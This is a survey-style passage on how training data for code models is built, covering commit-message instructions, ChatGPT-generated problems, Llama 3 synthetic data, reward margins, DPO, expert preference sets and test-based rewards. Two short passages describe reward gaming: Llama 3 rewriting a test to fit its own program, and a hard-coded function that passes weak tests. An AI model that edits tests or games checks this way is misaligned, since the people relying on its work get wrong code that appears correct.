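*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took instructions from messages that programmers had already written for one another. Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, stores a short message with each change, such as "Keep the original order when removing duplicates". The researchers treated the message and the old file as a request and the new file as the answer. They kept only changes to a single file, then selected messages that began with a command and did not refer to anything outside the change. This left 742,273 examples in 277 programming languages. They fine-tuned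 StarCoder, an open code model, on 5,000 of these and on 8,587 conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection of general chats.

To test the fine-tuned model, OctoCoder, the researchers inserted 984 bugs by hand into HumanEval solutions in six programming languages. OctoCoder fixed 30.4% of the Python bugs, compared with 8.7% for StarCoder, the model it was built on. About a fifth of the Python changes in the training data were bug fixes, which probably explains much of the gain. StarCoder also wrote code even when asked to explain a function, and fine-tuning on model-written coding examples alone did not fix this. The model needed examples with answers in English, which the chats provided.

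OctoPack resembles CoNaLa, which paired code from Stack Overflow with descriptions that programmers had written for their own purposes. The resemblance doesn't show that CoNaLa led to OctoPack. OctoPack does have a documented link to OpenAI's general method, because it cites InstructGPT as one of its precedents for instruction tuning.

Other researchers got their examples from ChatGPT. For *WizardCoder*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) started with Code Alpaca, a set of about 20,000 machine-written instructions, and used the model behind ChatGPT to make them harder. The model could add a constraint, replace a common requirement with a rarer one, require more steps or a faster program, or include faulty code to mislead the reader. "Remove duplicates from a list" might become "remove duplicates from a list in order, without using a set or a dictionary". Fine-tuning StarCoder on the resulting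 78,000 examples raised its pass@1 on HumanEval from 33.6% to 57.3%.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Magicoder*, pointed out that all of Code Alpaca came from 21 starting tasks, which could make it narrow. They instead showed a language model one to 15 consecutive lines from a random public file and asked it to invent a problem inspired by them, with a solution. Fine-tuning on 75,000 such problems raised a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama from 37.8% to 60.4%. They deliberately kept some incomplete solutions because they believed a model could still learn from them.

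In one experiment, fine-tuning a model on existing functions and comments from public projects made it worse. Existing code had helped Codex-S, but the Codex team had used tests to select that code. Comments are often vague about what a function does, while a model that writes a problem and its solution together can make them match.

Luo and colleagues describe InstructGPT's human-written instructions as the earlier approach and data generated by ChatGPT as a different one. Their account therefore documents that paid writers influenced the form of the generated data. The writers may also have influenced its content, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on answers that people wrote, and a model that imitates ChatGPT could pick up those people's habits. Neither *WizardCoder* nor *Magicoder* measures this effect. Muennighoff and colleagues avoided ChatGPT's answers, partly because OpenAI's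 terms forbid using them to develop competing models.

Meta later generated synthetic coding examples on a much larger scale, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports more than 2.7 million of them. The paper concedes that intensive human annotation could in theory fix the faults found in the model's code, but synthetic data cost less and did not depend on the annotators' expertise. About a million of the examples began with problems inspired by snippets of existing code, a step for which the paper appears to cite *Magicoder*.

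Llama 3 then solved each problem and wrote tests for its solution. If the program failed a test or an automatic check of its syntax and style, the model received the error and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. However, the model could change a test to suit its program, so a program could pass and still be wrong. The checks still mattered, because training the largest Llama 3 model on its own unchecked answers had not helped and could make it worse.

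Explanations of code can't be tested by running them, so they needed another method. The researchers had Llama 3 explain a piece of code, rewrite the code from the explanation alone, and judge how closely the result matched the original. If an explanation of the duplicates function doesn't mention preserving the original order, the rebuilt function may not preserve it. This method and its variants for documentation and debugging supplied about 1.2 million of the examples. OpenAI's applicants had described similar work in 2022, when a coding test asked them to explain their programs in English, but the Llama 3 researchers give no sign of having known about it.

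### Comparisons by larger and more specialised groups

Meta reused some of the early comparisons directly. For *Llama 2* (2023), its researchers collected about 1.4 million comparisons and combined them with public data, including Anthropic's comparisons, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and about a million pairs from Stack Exchange. They first trained reward models on the public data while they collected their own. They kept the public data because they saw no harm from it and it might help the reward models deal with unfamiliar answers.

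The annotators wrote a request, saw two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was. Anthropic had recorded the strength of each preference but, after removing the weakest, treated the rest alike. Meta's researchers added a margin m to the reward model's loss:

L = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good + m))

The margin is larger when the annotator's preference is stronger. If the preferred answer scores 0.8 higher than the other, the loss is 0.37 without a margin and 0.80 with a margin of 1, and the larger loss makes training push the scores further apart. The reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they rated one answer "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those where they were unsure or saw a negligible difference.

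The researchers had also paid for written demonstrations but stopped at 27,540. When they examined 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the human ones, so they concluded that they could put more of the effort into comparisons. This shift from writing demonstrations to comparing answers concerned general conversation, not code specifically.

Meta reported that 6.93% of its comparisons for Llama 3 were about coding but did not give the total. If Llama 3 used as many comparisons as Llama 2, about 98,000 would have been about coding. Coding comparisons took more reading than most because the answers averaged 463 tokens, compared with 271 for general English.

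Meta first trained a "code expert", a version of Llama 3 with extra training on a trillion tokens of mostly code, and used it to collect annotations. Better programs let annotators judge finer differences than whether the code crashes. Annotators could also improve their preferred answer by editing it or telling the model what to change. The edited version then ranked above both originals, as in the last phase of Anthropic's collection. Meta left out pairs in which one answer was only slightly better.

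They trained Llama 3 on these judgements with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a reward model's scores. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but the score of an answer comes from the model in training:

s = β × log(p / p₀)

where p is the probability that the model now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β controls the size of the scores. Training minimises log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_good)). Meta set β to 0.1. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the other half as likely, the scores differ by about 0.14 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

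*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. Suppose a model gives three programs probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and a judge prefers the first to the second. The loss is zero if the probabilities become 0.2, 0 and 0.8, even though the preferred program is now less likely and most of the probability is on the third, which nobody judged. Meta's researchers reduced this risk by adding a term to the loss that keeps preferred answers probable.

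NVIDIA published much more about who judged the code in its data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, including 8,857 about code. Scale AI recruited the code annotators, who needed work experience in software engineering. Python accounted for 38.2% of the code comparisons, and JavaScript, HTML and CSS together for 23.3%. C#, SQL, Java and C++ had about 5% each, and eight other languages made up the rest.

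The requests came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, and 17 models generated the answers. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale with no option for a tie, and each wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. They could search the web but not use a language model. They could also mark both answers as invalid, which removed the pair.

Wang and colleagues blame the poor quality of early collections, including Anthropic's, partly on the use of crowdworkers or volunteers with limited checks on their work. Their stricter requirements therefore respond to the early choice of general raters.

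The code judgements had a weighted kappa of 0.897, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. However, the researchers had kept only the three closest judgements for each pair and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points. If five people gave ratings of 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2, they would have dropped the last two. The figure describes only the judgements they kept, so we can't infer that programmers would normally agree this much.

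The instructions probably also increased agreement among annotators. They asked annotators to check that the code followed an established style and had enough comments, which programmers otherwise judge very differently. A shared rule makes the data more consistent, but it also replaces some of the annotators' taste with the buyer's.

### Tests as rewards

Code Llama used tests to select examples for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, tests score the model's own attempts throughout training, replacing the reward model. The model writes several programs for a problem that comes with tests. The developers run the programs in a sandbox, and a fixed rule turns each result into a number. The rest of the training works as in RLHF.

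The rule can give different rewards for different kinds of failure. *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (2024), a survey of how code is used in training language models, credits CodeRL, a 2022 method by Le and colleagues, with rewards that depend on how severe an error is. Such a rule might give −1 to a program with a missing bracket, −0.5 to one that crashes and −0.2 to one that returns a wrong answer. Zhong and colleagues had already rewarded SQL this way in 2017, giving invalid queries a lower reward than wrong ones. The survey cites both papers but doesn't show that CodeRL took its rule from the 2017 paper.

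Interest in this kind of training grew in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *OpenCodeInstruct* cites R1 as an example of how learning from execution can improve reasoning, and includes test results partly to support such training.

Suppose a program earns 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, and two of the model's eight attempts at a problem pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The method described earlier subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each passing program gets 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failing one gets about −0.6. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve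 only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

A tidy appearance cannot fool a test, but a test checks only what its writer thought to include. This function passes both tests from the first section, one with the list [3, 1, 3, 2, 1] and one with an empty list:

```python
def unique(items):
    return [3, 1, 2] if items else []
```

With only these tests, the code would earn the full reward, although a programmer would reject it at a glance. More tests would expose the problem, but they would still not measure readability or check the accompanying explanation.

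Meta's researchers found that Llama 3's users might also ask for code that a computer can't run, such as pseudocode or a change to a few lines of a longer program. They had earlier versions of Llama 3 give these answers one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only those that earned both. The model trained on the remaining answers did worse on benchmarks, mainly because the filter had removed too many answers to difficult requests. The researchers recovered the loss by revising answers to some of the hardest requests until they passed.

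Wang and colleagues note that researchers who train with rule-based rewards still stress the need for human feedback where answers are hard to verify. For Llama 3, Meta used tests for much of its synthetic code and human comparisons for general behaviour.

### Pairs that nobody judged

Researchers have also built comparisons without asking people to choose between answers. In *CodePMP*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) explicitly built on Anthropic's pre-training of reward models on website votes. They argued that public votes offered few examples of careful reasoning, so they took code from GitHub and had a model describe what each piece did. Two models, one with 6.7 billion parameters and one with 1.3 billion, then each wrote a program for every description. The researchers labelled the larger model's program as better without running either one.

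This label will often be right, but if the larger model writes `list(set(items))` and the smaller one writes the loop, the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer. The two models' answers had similar average lengths, so the labels at least don't teach a preference for long answers, as votes can. Like Askell and colleagues, the CodePMP team trained the reward model to rank the answers and imitate the better one at the same time, and found that this worked better than doing either alone.

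The tests of the reward models covered mathematics and logic. After pre-training on the code pairs, a small reward model ranked 81.9% of mathematical solutions correctly, up from 72.3% without them. A larger model pre-trained on the pairs needed only 500 further examples to match one trained on 40,000 examples without the pairs. The code pairs also worked better than pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit. None of these tests used programs, so they don't show that the reward models became better at judging code.

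Yin and colleagues used automatic measurements instead of the size of the model. They took 4,500 programming problems, added solutions from three code models to those that people had written, and built six sets of pairs:

| Quality | Program counted as better | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Higher score on tests, with hard tests counting for more | 3,868 |
| Security | Version without an inserted weakness | 3,145 |
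| Structure and style | No warning of the kind in question from a static analyser | 9,077 |
| Speed | Fewer processor instructions | 3,358 |
| Complexity | Fewer independent paths through the program | 3,392 |
| Conciseness | Fewer tokens | 3,349 |

Researchers compared supervised fine-tuning on the better programs with DPO on pairs of better and worse programs. Fine-tuning worked better for correctness, raising the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in five attempts from 20.8% to 27.0%, while DPO reached 25.4% and fine-tuning followed by DPO 25.8%. DPO was more useful for speed. Among the smallest model's correct programs, the share that ran faster than a reference solution rose from 85.7% after fine-tuning to 93.8% after adding DPO. This did not hold for every model, and one became less likely to write a fast program when DPO followed fine-tuning.

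Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a best answer exists. Once a program passes every test, it cannot become more correct, but even a fast program can usually be made faster. Askell and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2021, when they found that imitation did about as well as a reward model on pass-or-fail code. The newer result is not a direct replication, because Yin and colleagues trained the models that write programs, while Askell and colleagues ranked finished programs.

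No person judged any of the paper's pairs, although its title refers to human preferences. Most programmers prefer correct and secure code, but the shortest program can be the hardest to read, and counting tokens would treat every comment as a fault. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, describes a method called DSTC that goes further and builds its pairs from programs and tests written by the model itself. DSTC shares the weakness of other methods that use a model to check its own work.

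In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model judge code more like people do. They used votes from BigCodeArena, where users had run both programs before choosing. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with 32 billion parameters, predicted 60.4% of the votes correctly when asked directly for its preference. Existing methods that had a model write grading criteria and score each program separately did worse, at 48.1% to 55.0%.

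CriterAlign also begins with criteria for the request, such as whether a game's controls respond. The model compares the two programs on each criterion, and splits the criterion into narrower ones if they tie. It then repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order and discards any verdict that changes. It weighs the remaining verdicts and chooses a program or a tie.

The researchers added guidance based on about 950 votes. A language model guessed why people had voted as they did, and another compared these guesses with the judge's reasons and summarised what the judge tended to overlook or overvalue. Accuracy on the other 3,785 votes was 66.3% with this guidance and 62.2% without it, so the guidance accounted for more than two-thirds of the improvement. This documents the influence of human judgement on the guidance, although the voters' reasons were a model's guesses.

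Human experts agreed with BigCodeArena's voters more than 80% of the time, more often than CriterAlign did. The experts judged a smaller sample under different conditions, but the gap suggests that CriterAlign is still a poor substitute for a second programmer.

### What people are still needed for

Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, even though these companies had the strongest models. The researchers took this as a sign that specialists' work remained valuable. The 2026 reports about Mercor and OpenAI's contractors show that the practice has continued. Neither report was specifically about programmers, but platforms such as Outlier have advertised for them.

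Tests have probably changed what model developers need from programmers. Training with verifiable rewards uses an environment made up of a task, any files and tools the model needs, and a way to score the result. People don't have to write the answer, but they do have to make sure that the task is clear and the tests catch wrong solutions. Meta documented a similar division of work for mathematics in 2024, when it asked people for problems in areas where Llama 3 was weak and had the model write the solutions. For code, the hand-written problems in HumanEval and the bugs in OctoPack are public examples of this work, although the researchers used them for evaluation. It is reasonable to infer from the method that laboratories now pay programmers to build whole environments, but these papers do not document it.

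Grading criteria can extend this approach to qualities that tests miss. A programmer might specify that a web page must work on a phone, explain errors to the user and not store passwords as plain text, and a model could check each point. Li and colleagues cite several papers from 2025 and 2026 that use such criteria as rewards. CriterAlign's results suggest that criteria work better when human choices inform them. However, a model writes the criteria in CriterAlign, so it is not evidence that developers buy them from people.

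Expert review is still useful for checking these automatic judges. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found developers and model judges can give systematically different weight to the same qualities of code. Anyone who used only model judges might never notice such a difference.

Unpaid users supply some of this information, including the conversations that NVIDIA used and the votes on BigCodeArena. Li and colleagues also cite Copilot Arena, a 2025 platform for evaluating code models in real use. People who choose code for their own projects know what they need it for. But while working, they may favour code that saves time at that moment, and problems maintaining it may appear only months later.
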